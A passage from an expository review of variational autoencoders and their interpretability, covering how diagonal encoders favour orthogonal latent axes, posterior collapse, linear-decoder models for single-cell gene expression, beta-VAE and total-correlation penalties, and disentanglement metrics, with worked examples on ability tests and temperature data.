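The ELBO equals the log-likelihood only if the encoder matches this posterior. With a diagonal D, the encoder can match it only if the matrix above is diagonal, which requires WᵀW to be diagonal. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the dot products of different columns of W, so the columns must be orthogonal.

The likelihood does not require this. It is at its maximum for any

W = U(Λ − σ²I)^½ R

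where U contains the leading principal components, which are orthogonal, Λ contains the variances along them, and R is an arbitrary rotation. If the variances all differ, the columns of W are orthogonal only when R does no more than reorder the latents and flip their signs. The ELBO therefore selects the principal components themselves, whereas the likelihood selects only the space they span.

The first table of loadings for the four ability tests has no zero entries, and the dot product of its two columns is 0.41. If every test has a noise variance of 0.5, the best diagonal encoder gives a bound that is 0.037 below the log-likelihood per person. This gap is tiny, but over 1,000 people it adds up to 37 units in favour of the principal components, even though the likelihood is the same for both sets of loadings.

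Lucas and colleagues also show that training cannot get stuck at a wrong rotation in this linear case. Turning W slightly towards orthogonal columns always raises the ELBO, because the likelihood stays the same and the encoder can match the posterior more closely.

### The same effect in deep decoders

A deep decoder has no single matrix W, but it is nearly linear close to any given point. Rolínek and colleagues use this to extend the argument. The encoder adds noise to each latent, with standard deviation σₖ for latent k. The decoder passes that noise on to the features, where the expected squared error is about

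Σₖ σₖ² ‖Jₖ‖²

where ‖Jₖ‖ is the length of the k-th column of the Jacobian. Training could reduce this error by making every σₖ tiny, but the penalty in the ELBO charges for precision. The best use of a limited budget is to encode precisely the latents with long columns and let the others be noisy. The error that remains depends on the product of the column lengths.

Rotating the latents changes this product. With two latents, the columns are the sides of a parallelogram whose area is the same after any rotation. The product of the side lengths is at least this area, and equals it only when the sides meet at a right angle, so the error is smallest when the columns are orthogonal. In a linear-decoder example from Rolínek and colleagues, a 45-degree rotation raises the minimum error from 24.5 to 52.4 in the same units. The best rotation would give 23.2.

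The argument also counts against the twisted decoder, because its two columns are far from orthogonal at w = (1, 0). If the features have little noise, a diagonal encoder loses about 0.6 units of log-likelihood per person there, so training penalizes this twist, though it would penalize a gentler one less.

None of this was the purpose of the diagonal covariance, which makes the computation easier, hence "by accident" in the paper's title. To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues compared encoders with diagonal and full covariance matrices. They used dSprites, a set of artificial images of simple shapes that vary in position, size and orientation. A distance of zero in this table means that the columns are exactly orthogonal, and a disentanglement score of 1 would be perfect:

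| Model | Distance from orthogonality | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| VAE, diagonal covariance | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Autoencoder with no added noise | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | not measured |

The diagonal covariance clearly matters, since allowing a full one removes most of the benefit, but the best score is only 0.33. On handwritten digits, the ordinary VAE showed a real but weak preference for orthogonal columns, with a distance of 1.59, compared with 1.93 for the full-covariance model and 2.11 for a random decoder.

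Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the diagonal Gaussian encoder of a β-VAE with a normalising flow, a network that can turn a Gaussian into almost any shape of distribution. All five disentanglement scores fell on both datasets, even though a more flexible encoder can match the independent prior more closely. This suggests that independence between the latents is not what separates the factors. On 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes, one score fell from 0.53 to 0.18. The 0.53 is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.30, so how well the same β-VAE separates the factors varies widely between runs.

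This result means that fit and readability can conflict. The preference for particular axes comes from the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood, which researchers use flexible encoders to close. If an encoder matched every posterior exactly, the latents would be as arbitrary as they are under the likelihood.

### When are orthogonal effects enough?

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, explains why the effect is unreliable. For a VAE with Gaussian noise, the best encoder covariance Σₓ for an observation x satisfies

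Σₓ⁻¹ = I + (1/σ²) E_q[ JᵀJ − Σⱼ (xⱼ − fⱼ(z)) Hⱼ ]

where Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of feature j with respect to the latents. For a linear decoder, the second derivatives are zero, and this reduces to the probabilistic PCA result. For a deep decoder, a diagonal encoder puts pressure on the whole bracket to be diagonal, and only on average over the latent values that the encoder considers plausible for x. The Jacobian term need not be diagonal at every point, and nothing constrains the decoder in places where the encoder puts no data.

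Orthogonal columns would not be enough to determine the latents, even if training achieved them everywhere. For data that form a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, one decoder might use horizontal and vertical position as its latents, and another might use distance from the centre and direction. In both pairs, the latents are independent and move a point at right angles to each other. According to Allen, *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves that orthogonality alone does not make the latents unique, whereas preserving angles in Hyvärinen and Pajunen's sense does.

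Allen adds a second condition, that the distance the output moves per unit of one latent must not depend on the other latents. A pair of latents for distance and direction from a centre violates this condition, because a one-degree turn moves a point further when it is far from the centre. Allen proves that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for each latent to control its own independent component of the decoder's output. On dSprites, diagonal encoders came closer to meeting the first condition than the second.

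Simon and colleagues instead assume that every combination of latent values is possible, though the latents may be correlated. For a ball on a rectangular field, this favours horizontal and vertical position over direction and distance from the centre, because the maximum distance depends on the direction. They also need a technical condition that excludes interactions that appear only when several latents change at once. Under these assumptions, they prove that the latents are unique up to order and a rescaling of each one.

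They then trained 720 normalising flows as generative models of artificial data. All of them fitted about equally well, but those without a constraint consistently failed to recover the true latents, while those with a penalty on non-orthogonal columns often recovered them almost perfectly. The indeterminacy is therefore a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. The penalty works when the true effects are orthogonal, as they were here because the researchers generated the data that way. Biologists cannot assume this, because two processes that act on many of the same genes in the same direction have non-orthogonal effects.

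### Why the chosen axes may mean little

The ability tests show what can go wrong. Suppose that the verbal and spatial loadings are the truth, and that every test has the same noise. A linear VAE with a diagonal encoder and unlimited data would then settle on the axes in the last two columns:

| Test | True verbal | True spatial | VAE axis 1 | VAE axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.71 | −0.38 |
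| Reading | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.69 | −0.24 |
| Maze | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Puzzle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The VAE has found two factors, general ability and being better with shapes than words. Every test depends a little on both of the true abilities, so the true columns are not orthogonal and the ELBO rules them out. The VAE would find the same two factors on every run, up to order and sign, so a reproducibility check would falsely reassure an analyst.

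In the version with zeros, where each test depends on one ability, the columns are orthogonal. But they are also equally long, so they stay orthogonal after any rotation, and the ELBO is the same for all rotations.

Allen, however, argues that in the linear case, failing to recover the rotation of the true latents "is not a lack of identification", because the rotation has no effect on the data. This is reasonable for someone who wants to describe the distribution, and the principal components are a good choice for this. But this definition doesn't help a psychologist who wants to know whether there is a separate verbal ability, because the answer depends on the rotation.

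Variance also depends on how the features are measured. If an analyst records one test in units ten times smaller, its variance grows a hundredfold, and the first principal component turns towards it. Factor analysis would only multiply that test's loadings by ten. In photographs, a change of lighting can alter more pixels than a change of expression, so a VAE may encode lighting in its most precise latent.

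Some factors don't fit on a single axis. Kalinin points out that images of an object at every orientation can form a ring in the latent space. Orientation is then the position around the ring, which takes two latents to describe. A traversal of either latent cuts across the middle of the ring, where there may be no data. Kalinin concludes that lining up with the axes "does not by itself imply separation of physical factors".

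### Latents the decoder ignores

In the best-fitting W, the squared length of the k-th column is λₖ − σ², where λₖ is the variance of the data along the k-th principal component and σ² is the noise variance. If σ² is larger than λₖ, the best column is zero, so the decoder ignores that latent and the encoder returns the prior for every observation. Researchers call this posterior collapse. With the four tests above, λ is 1.97 for the first axis and 1.11 for the second, so fixing the noise variance at 1.2 instead of the true 0.5 would remove the second axis from the model.

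A collapsed latent is harmless in itself and even helps the reader, who has one fewer column to interpret. But the number of surviving latents is not a reliable estimate of the number of factors in the data, because it also depends on σ². Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on handwritten digits and counted a latent as collapsed if its penalty was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images. About 90% of the latents collapsed when σ² was fixed at 10, and none did when it was fixed at 0.01. Many public implementations fix σ² at 1.

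Learning σ² during training improved the fit, but the number of latents the models used still depended on the starting value of σ². Models that started at 10 ended with an average ELBO of −1,022 and used about 50 latents, while those that started at 0.1 reached −1,025 and used about 140. The difference in ELBO is smaller than the variation between runs, so two models can fit the digits about equally well even when one uses nearly three times as many latents as the other.

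Lucas and colleagues show that collapse in the linear case comes from the likelihood itself, not from the penalty in the ELBO, which many researchers had blamed. A more accurate encoder would therefore not cure it. In *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*, Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2022) found that nonlinear VAEs often have the opposite problem and use too many latents. On artificial data of known dimension, training tended to produce a decoder with more dimensions than the data, even when the reconstruction was nearly perfect.

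Collapse can also hide an important factor. In Kalinin's two-state example, with β = 1, the encoder separates the states only if a² is greater than σ², the same threshold as in the linear case. A subtle difference between healthy and diseased cells could fall below this threshold, and so could a distinctive but very rare state. The analyst would see no latent for the disease and might wrongly conclude that the data contain no sign of it.

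Latents that the decoder ignores can still look meaningful when analysts plot the encoder's means, as they usually do. Bonheme (2023), in *The Polarised Regime of Variational Autoencoders*, found that the means of ignored latents can correlate with those of latents in use. In 300 snapshots of a β-VAE during training on dSprites, the three ignored latents were the ones most often correlated with others. Their means barely vary, but a correlation coefficient doesn't depend on the size of the variation. An analyst could easily give such a latent a name, although changing it would not affect the image. Checking the encoder's standard deviation guards against this mistake, since it stays close to 1 for an ignored latent.

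Bonheme also describes mixed latents, which the model uses for some observations but not for others. A loading cannot vary in this way because it is the same for every observation. To read a mixed latent, the analyst has to find out which observations it applies to and how it affects them.

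## How much fit does a linear decoder give up?

Because a neural-network decoder is hard to interpret, an analyst might accept a worse fit from a linear model in exchange for a table of loadings. How much worse depends on the measure of fit and, above all, on how many latents the linear model has.

An invented example shows why. Let t ~ N(0, 1) be the outdoor temperature, measured from a comfortable level. Two thermometers record t. Two electricity meters record t² − 1, because people use more power on both cold days and hot days. Each of the four features also has a little noise. The covariance between a thermometer and a meter is

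Cov(t, t² − 1) = E[t³] − E[t] = 0

because hot and cold days cancel. The thermometers still covary with each other, and so do the meters, with a covariance of E[t⁴] − 1 = 2. After the usual rotation towards zeros, factor analysis reports:

| Feature | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer A | 1 | 0 |
| Thermometer B | 1 | 0 |
| Meter A | 0 | 1.41 |
| Meter B | 0 | 1.41 |

The loadings are an ideal example of Thurstone's simple structure. An analyst would name the factors "temperature" and "power demand" and conclude that they are unrelated, although the first determines the second exactly. More data would make the loadings more precise without revealing the mistake. The analyst would discover it by plotting one factor's scores against the other's, since the points would form a U.

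In the earlier U-shaped example, factor analysis found nothing shared because there was only one feature of each kind. Here it finds one factor too many, but the extra factor is useful. With a single latent, principal component analysis (PCA) would capture the variation in the meters, which vary more, but not in the thermometers. That accounts for two-thirds of the shared variance. With two latents, PCA captures all the shared variance, as a curved decoder does with one.

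A linear model with enough latents can match a curved one on reconstruction error and still be a poor model of the distribution. The true second factor is (t² − 1)/√2, which is never below −0.71, but the linear model treats it as Gaussian, so about 24% of the days it simulates fall below that limit and have less power demand than is possible. Its likelihood is also lower, because it spreads its probability over a whole plane while the real data lie close to a curve. When the noise is small, each tenfold reduction in its standard deviation widens the log-likelihood gap by about 2.3 units per observation.

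The number of extra latents depends on how many different curves the features follow. Two more instruments recording t³ − 3t would add a third factor, uncorrelated with the other two. The table would then have three columns for one cause, with nothing to show that they belong together.

Treppner, Binder and Hess (2022), in *Interpretable generative deep learning*, describe a similar case in biology, a circuit of three genes in which the first and third work only if the second is active. A single linear latent is a weighted sum of the three expression levels, and that sum can be about the same whether the circuit is on or off. A single nonlinear latent could represent the activity of the first and third genes on the condition that the second is expressed. A linear model could keep all the information by using three latents, but it would then have as many latents as there are genes.

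### A neural encoder with a linear decoder

Single-cell gene expression data are well suited to measuring how much fit a linear decoder gives up, because the datasets are large and biologists want to know which genes each latent affects. The data are counts of RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. scVI, a widely used VAE for these data, passes the latents through a neural network to get each gene's expected share of the cell's RNA. It multiplies that share by a factor for the cell's total count, then adds noise suited to counts.

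Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, created the linearly decoded VAE (LDVAE) by replacing scVI's decoder network with a matrix that has one row per gene and one column per latent. The encoder is still a neural network, which doesn't make the model harder to read and keeps a VAE's main practical advantage, its speed on large datasets. Svensson and colleagues fitted a ten-latent version to 1,949,131 cells and estimated that this takes less than an hour on a consumer graphics card.

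The name suggests that expected expression is a weighted sum of the latents, and the equation in the paper says so: μ = zWᵀ. That cannot be the whole model. Under the prior, z and −z are equally likely, so a gene's expected expression would be negative as often as positive. scVI avoids negative values with a softmax, which exponentiates every gene's output and divides by the total:

ρ_g = exp(w_g · z) / Σₕ exp(w_h · z)

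where ρ_g is the expected share of gene g and w_g is its row of loadings. Choi, Li and Quon (2023), in *siVAE*, built what they call an identical implementation of LDVAE, and their equations keep the softmax after the linear map. Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, likewise compare LDVAE to GLM-PCA, a version of PCA for counts that exponentiates a weighted sum.

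The softmax changes what a loading means. Suppose that a cell has only three genes, with loadings of 2, 1 and 0 on a single latent:

| z | Gene A (loading 2) | Gene B (loading 1) | Gene C (loading 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Gene B has a positive loading, but its share rises and then falls as z increases. Gene C has a loading of zero, but its share changes as much as gene A's. Adding 5 to all three loadings would leave every number in the table the same, so a loading of zero has no special meaning here.

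Each unit increase in z multiplies the ratio of A's expression to B's by e, or about 2.7, regardless of the cell's starting point or its other latents. An LDVAE loading can therefore be interpreted, but only relative to other loadings in the same column. Taken alone, it approximates a gene's change in log expression if the latent mostly affects genes that make up a small share of the cell's RNA. Haemoglobin genes in developing red blood cells can easily violate this condition.

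LDVAE also inherits the rotation problem, because its latents are Gaussian and affect the genes only through Wz. As in the linear VAE of Lucas and colleagues, any preference for particular axes has to come from the encoder.

### What the table costs and what it contains

Svensson and colleagues compared the full VAE with four versions of LDVAE on 125,775 cells from 411 mouse embryos. The full VAE had a smaller reconstruction error than all four. They show the gap in a chart and say that LDVAE provides interpretability "without sacrificing much accuracy".

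The best of the four linear-decoder versions used Gaussian latents and batch normalisation, which rescales each gene's output, so an analyst has to multiply each gene's loadings by its scale before comparing them. Another version constrains the latents to be positive and sum to 1, so that each cell is a blend of typical cells. Svensson and colleagues found this version easier to interpret, since a higher value always means more of something, but its reconstruction error was higher.

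With 20 latents, the table had sensible entries. Latent 2 was associated with Pou5f1 and Tdgf1, two genes important in the development of the epiblast, the tissue that gives rise to the embryo itself. Latent 17 was associated with the beta-globin genes, which are characteristic of red blood cells and their precursors. Together the two latents separated three known cell types.

This shows that the table can recover familiar biology. It is weaker evidence that the other 18 columns mean something, because people can find a name for almost any list. The three cell types were also already labelled, so Svensson and colleagues could look for latents that separated them.

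The scvi-tools documentation for *LDVAE* lists two drawbacks of the linear decoder: less capacity than scVI and less ability to combine data with complex batch effects. Batch effects are technical differences between experiments, such as two laboratories using different equipment. A decoder that only adds a correction for each batch cannot describe a difference that affects some cell types more than others.

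### A dial between linear and nonlinear

Choi and colleagues tried to keep the neural decoder and get a table as well. In their model, siVAE, each gene f has its own short vector v_f, with as many entries as there are latents. One network transforms the cell's latents z_c and another transforms the gene's vector. The expected expression of the gene in that cell is the dot product of the two outputs:

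x_cf ≈ h(z_c) · g(v_f)

So far nothing makes the entries of v_f behave like loadings. Choi and colleagues therefore add a second term to the ELBO, with weight γ. Apart from a constant, it is the average of

−(γ/2) (x_cf − z_c · v_f)²

A term weighted by γ rewards the model if the product of latents and gene vectors, without either network, also predicts the data. The gene vectors then serve as a table of loadings. The default γ is 0.05, so the neural prediction counts for much more than the linear one.

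The table is a linear summary of the decoder, and the decoder's output can differ from it. In the temperature example, siVAE with one latent could learn z = t and reconstruct all four features. But the best straight-line prediction of t² − 1 from t has a slope of zero, so both meters would have loadings of about zero. A reader of the table could conclude that temperature does not affect power demand, even though the decoder had learned how it does.

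Choi and colleagues checked their table against three standard methods for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, and 0.98 for one of the methods, DeepLIFT. But these methods give a separate effect for every cell, which Choi and colleagues boiled down to a single number per gene and latent before making the comparison. High agreement therefore means that the table is a good summary of the effects, and leaves open how much they vary from cell to cell. (Applying the same methods to the encoder gave very different answers, so it matters which half of a VAE an analyst tries to interpret.)

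The main test of fit used 177,376 cells of 40 types from fetal livers. Choi and colleagues gave every model two latents, trained it on four-fifths of the cells, and placed the remaining cells in the latent space. They predicted each cell's type from its 80 nearest neighbours. The score was the average accuracy over cell types, so rare types counted as much as common ones.

siVAE did about as well as an ordinary VAE, and LDVAE did significantly worse. Setting γ to zero improved siVAE only slightly, so the table came cheap. As Choi and colleagues raised γ from 0 to 100, the accuracy moved smoothly from that of the unconstrained model to that of a fully linear version. An analyst can therefore choose a point between the two instead of one or the other. The sweep measures only one side of the bargain, though. It shows how much accuracy each increase in γ costs, but not how much more faithful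 the table becomes in return.

The linear decoder seems to explain only part of the gap in fit between LDVAE and the VAE. The fully linear version of siVAE fit better than LDVAE but worse than the nonlinear siVAE, and only the difference between the two siVAE versions can be attributed to linearity.

Choi and colleagues attribute the first difference to the network that produces the gene vectors. But their linear version also uses Gaussian noise on rescaled data, whereas LDVAE uses a count distribution and a softmax. When they gave the nonlinear siVAE a count distribution, its accuracy fell. LDVAE's count distribution may therefore explain part of its poor result, even though such distributions are supposed to suit these data better.

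Classification accuracy is also an indirect measure of fit, because a model could describe the variation within each cell type very well without classifying more accurately.

### Two latents or fifty?

Two latents make the cells easy to plot, but they severely restrict a linear decoder. With two latents, it can only produce expression profiles that lie on a plane, and it could need up to 39 latents to reproduce the average profiles of 40 cell types exactly. A neural decoder with two latents can give each cell type its own region of the plot and map each region to any profile.

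In practice, analysts rarely limit PCA to two components except to plot data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues report that common software packages default to 50 components for PCA, while scVI defaults to 10 latents. So although comparing two methods with equal numbers of latents tests their expressiveness, an analyst choosing between them would usually give the linear one more latents.

In *Dr.VAE*, a paper on predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs, Rampasek, Hidru and colleagues (2017) compared how well a VAE and PCA reconstructed the expression of 903 genes with different numbers of latents. They measured the rank correlation between the original and reconstructed values. The VAE did better with fewer than about 20 latents. With more, PCA did better, and they suspected that the VAE was overfitting.

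The size of the network makes this plausible. With 20 latents, PCA has about 18,000 loadings. The VAE's decoder, with hidden layers of 300 and 500 units, has about 600,000 weights for the expected expression alone, and the researchers had fewer than 1,300 untreated cell lines. With a larger dataset, the crossover might well come at more than 20 latents.

Better reconstruction did not guarantee more useful latents either. Rampasek and colleagues also predicted drug response from 100 latents, well into the range where PCA reconstructs better. They used a simple classifier on each method's latents and averaged the scores over 19 drugs. Compared with the same classifier on the raw expression data, PCA's components improved the score by 0.05% and a VAE's latents by 2.58%. The VAE had also learned from measurements of cells before and after treatment, which may account for its small advantage.

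A more recent comparison uses much more data. Mahmud, Kochat and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Spatial Transcriptomics*, analysed 191,125 cells from bile duct tumours, with a panel of 480 genes. The following are some of their results, where NMF is the linear method that allows only nonnegative numbers:

| Model | Latents | Mean squared error | Variance explained |
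|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 5 | 1.595 | 20.2% |
| VAE | 5 | 1.457 | 27.1% |
| Autoencoder | 40 | 1.600 | 19.9% |
| NMF | 20 | 1.401 | 29.9% |

With five latents each, the VAE's error is about 9% lower than NMF's, but NMF with 20 latents has a lower error than the five-latent VAE. As in the temperature example, this time on real data, the linear model recovers the lost fit by using more columns. The reader then has 9,600 loadings to inspect instead of 2,400.

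The extra columns had some biological meaning. Mahmud and colleagues grouped the cells by their latents and tested whether each group's characteristic genes matched known gene sets. NMF with 20 latents scored about 3.4 on this measure and the VAE about 2.3, but the VAE produced tighter groups.

A more expressive model does not always fit better. The autoencoder has a neural decoder and 40 latents, so in principle it could represent anything that NMF can represent with five. It still had a slightly larger error, presumably because the way Mahmud and colleagues trained it did not find a solution as good as NMF's.

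The comparison has some weaknesses. Mahmud and colleagues measured the errors on the whole dataset, including the cells used for training. They also reduced the random noise in the VAE's latents to a tenth of its normal size and gave the penalty a weight of only 0.2, so their VAE is closer than usual to a plain autoencoder.

The paper also reports results for PCA, but these are hard to believe. With five components, PCA supposedly explains −29% of the variance, which is worse than predicting the same average value for everything. The reconstruction formula multiplies the component scores by the loadings without adding back each gene's average, which PCA subtracts at the start. This omission would explain the negative numbers, and it makes NMF the safer linear comparison.

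Most biologists care about measures other than reconstruction error, and linear methods often do well on these. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues review a simulation in which the true neighbours of each cell were known. PCA on log-transformed counts preserved these neighbours at least as well as more complex methods, provided that it had a reasonable number of components. In another benchmark, which compared clusters of cells with known types, a version of PCA ranked above scVI. However, scVI was among the best methods for combining datasets from different experiments, a task on which a linear decoder is weak, according to LDVAE's own documentation.

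The evidence from gene expression therefore suggests that a linear decoder gives up a modest amount of fit. It fits clearly worse than a nonlinear decoder when it has only a few latents or has to model complicated differences between experiments. Adding latents closes much of the gap in reconstruction, and sometimes all of it.

### What a neural decoder cannot fit either

A neural decoder with few latents is also limited, because almost every VAE, like factor analysis, assumes that the features are independent given the latents. In *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders*, Biroli, Welling and Vitelli (2026) work out what this assumption rules out.

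Split the features into any two groups, A and B. Under the assumption, whatever A reveals about B must pass through the latents. For a VAE that fits the data, this gives

I(x_A; x_B) ≤ I(x; z) ≤ R ≈ d log(1/σ)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one set of variables reveals about another. R is the average of the penalty in the ELBO, d is the number of latents, and σ is the encoder's typical standard deviation, which the approximation assumes is small. The penalty that discourages a VAE from using its latents is therefore also a measure of how much information they can carry.

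A latent with σ = 0.1 carries about 2.3 units of information, enough to distinguish roughly ten values. If two halves of the data share 8 units, the model needs four such latents, or one with σ = 0.0003. A more flexible decoder would not change this, because it can only use the information in the latents.

To test this, Biroli and colleagues used the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets called spins. Each spin points up or down and tends to align with its immediate neighbours. At the temperature where the magnet changes phase, the information shared by two halves of the grid grows with the length of the boundary between them. A VAE with one latent, trained on 8-by-8 grids, reproduced the average magnetisation but not the correlations between pairs of spins. The same kind of VAE worked well for a magnet in which every spin interacts equally with every other, because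 a single number then summarises the influence of all the spins.

This qualifies the claim that a VAE can represent almost arbitrary dependencies among features. It can with enough latents, or with sufficiently precise ones, but data with many local interactions may need far more latents than anyone would want to interpret. An analyst who checked only the average magnetisation would have thought the one-latent VAE fitted well.

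The same paper has two cases where a linear decoder is sufficient. In the Hopfield model, a network of spins stores several patterns, and the log-odds that a spin points up are a weighted sum of the latents. Biroli and colleagues trained a VAE with an ordinary neural decoder on samples from a network of 64 spins and four patterns. They computed the Jacobian of the decoder's log-odds, averaged it over 512 draws of the latents, and used independent component analysis to undo the arbitrary rotation. This recovered all four patterns perfectly. A neural decoder can therefore be interpretable. If the true effects are linear on some scale, the decoder can learn them, and its Jacobian on that scale is then a table of loadings.

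The second case is a recording of 40 nerve cells in a salamander's retina during 145 showings of a short film. Biroli and colleagues divided the recording into steps of 20 milliseconds and noted which cells fired in each. Here they deliberately used a linear decoder, with two latents whose distributions were learned from the data instead of fixed as Gaussian. Each cell has two loadings and a constant that determine its log-odds of firing. The decoder has no softmax across the cells, so increasing a latent always makes a cell with a positive loading on it more likely to fire.

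The model closely matched how often different groups of ten cells fired together and how similar the activity was at two randomly chosen moments. It has 80 loadings, whereas an earlier model of the same recordings used about 800 parameters for the interactions between pairs of cells. It did much better than a model in which the cells fire independently, but Biroli and colleagues did not compare it with a neural decoder. A neural decoder might fit these recordings better, though there is little room for improvement on the statistics they checked.

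## Can a penalty on the latents give both?

A linear decoder is easy to interpret because it can represent so few kinds of effect. Many researchers have instead kept the neural decoder and changed the training objective to encourage each latent to match one factor of variation in the data, a property they call disentanglement. A latent that only turned a head from side to side could be given a name that applied to every observation. Its effect on each feature could still vary between observations, so a table of loadings would not be able to describe it.

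### The price of a larger β

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, maximises the ELBO with extra weight on its divergence term:

E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − β KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

With β = 1 this is the ELBO. A larger β pulls the encoder's output harder towards the prior, in which the latents are independent. Researchers hoped this would make the latents separate the factors.

The trouble is that the divergence also limits how much information the latents carry about the features. Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, prove that raising β never increases the divergence of the best-fitting model and never improves its reconstruction. They also prove that the ELBO itself is highest at β = 1. The β-VAE objective equals ELBO + (1 − β)KL, and at its maximum a small change in β gives

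d ELBO / dβ = (β − 1) · d KL / dβ

The divergence cannot rise with β, so above β = 1 the ELBO can only stay level or fall.

The four ability tests show how steep the cost can be. If the noise has a fixed variance σ², dividing the whole objective by β turns it into the objective of an ordinary VAE with noise variance βσ², apart from a constant. A linear β-VAE therefore ignores any principal component whose variance is below βσ². In the tests where every ability affects every score a little, the two components have variances of 1.97 and 1.11, and σ² is 0.5:

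| β | Information in latent 1 | Information in latent 2 | Squared error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.08 |

At β = 4 the model predicts the average score for everyone. Raising β doesn't make the latents easier to interpret. The decoder's columns get shorter until they vanish, but they keep pointing along the same two principal components and never correspond to verbal and spatial ability.

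A larger β can have more effect in a deep decoder, and it raised the disentanglement score in the dSprites comparison by Rolínek and colleagues. But Sikka and colleagues give a reason to expect a limit. The encoder treats the latents as independent given one person's scores, and a larger β enforces this more strongly. However, latents that are independent across people are usually dependent given the scores. If someone does well on a test that draws on both verbal and spatial ability, evidence that their verbal ability is low suggests that their spatial ability is high. In simulations, Sikka and colleagues found that the inferred latents were most accurate at some finite β and less accurate above it.

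### Penalising only the dependence

The divergence mixes several things together, and not all of them have to do with disentanglement. Average the encoder's distributions over the whole dataset and call the result q(z). Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, show that the average divergence is then exactly

I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

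The first term is the mutual information between an observation and its latents, and reconstruction depends on it. The second is the total correlation, which is zero when the latents are independent across the dataset. For two Gaussian latents, it is 0.14 if their correlation is 0.5 and 0.83 if their correlation is 0.9. The third measures how far the distribution of each latent, taken alone, is from its Gaussian prior.

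A β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argue that the extra penalty on mutual information may be neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary ELBO and subtracts γ times the total correlation. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues multiplies the total correlation inside the ELBO by β, which gives the same objective as FactorVAE with γ = β − 1.

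The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard because q(z) has one component for every observation in the dataset. FactorVAE takes a batch of latent vectors and makes a second batch by shuffling each latent separately across the observations, which destroys any dependence between latents. It then trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two batches apart. If D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a vector being unshuffled, the average of log(D/(1 − D)) over the unshuffled vectors approximates the total correlation. The β-TCVAE instead estimates q(z) from each batch with a weighted formula, which needs no extra network but introduces some bias.

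On dSprites and a set of artificial 3D faces, Chen and colleagues found that as β increased, the β-TCVAE disentangled better than the β-VAE and also fit the data better. Kim and Mnih report that FactorVAE also disentangled more at equal reconstruction quality. These methods reduce the loss in reconstruction quality but don't eliminate it. Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* that every added penalty loosens the bound on the likelihood, so lower reconstruction quality is expected.

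Independent latents also need not be interpretable. Kim and Mnih note that an encoder that returns the prior for every observation has a total correlation of zero but carries no information about the data. More seriously, rotated Gaussian latents are still independent, so the penalty is the same whether the latents are verbal and spatial ability or general ability and a bent for shapes. If the true abilities correlate, as they do in most studies of test scores, the penalty counts against the correct latents.

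### Keeping score

To compare methods, researchers needed a number. Two common ones are the DCI disentanglement score and the mutual information gap (MIG).

For DCI, the analyst trains a model to predict each true factor from the latents and records how important each latent was to each prediction. A latent scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. To compute this score, the analyst scales the latent's importances to sum to 1 and subtracts their entropy from 1, using logarithms to the base of the number of factors. The DCI score is the average over latents, with more weight on those that matter more.

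MIG starts from the factors instead. For each factor, it takes the two latents that carry the most information about it, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. MIG is the average of these normalized gaps over all the factors.

Suppose that some images vary in size and orientation, and that a model with three latents gives these amounts of information, already divided by each factor's entropy:

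| Factor | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Orientation | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The gap is 0.6 for size and 0 for orientation, so MIG is 0.3. If the importances for DCI are in the same proportions, latents 1 and 3 each score 1, because each relates to one factor. Latent 2 splits its importance one-third to two-thirds between the two factors and scores 0.08. The weighted average is 0.69. MIG is much lower because it penalises a factor that takes up two latents. But as Kalinin points out, orientation may need two.

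Some scores have worse problems. Higgins and colleagues proposed fixing one factor, varying the others, and scoring a model by how accurately a trained classifier identifies the fixed factor from the latents. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% without representing orientation at all, because the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination. Their replacement score predicts the fixed factor only from which latent varies least, relative to its usual spread. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the scores still do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

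Computing any of these scores requires the true factors, usually for thousands of observations. These are easy to get for dSprites because a program drew every image from known values. Biologists studying cells don't know the true factors, and would have little need for the model if they did.

### Testing the latents on people

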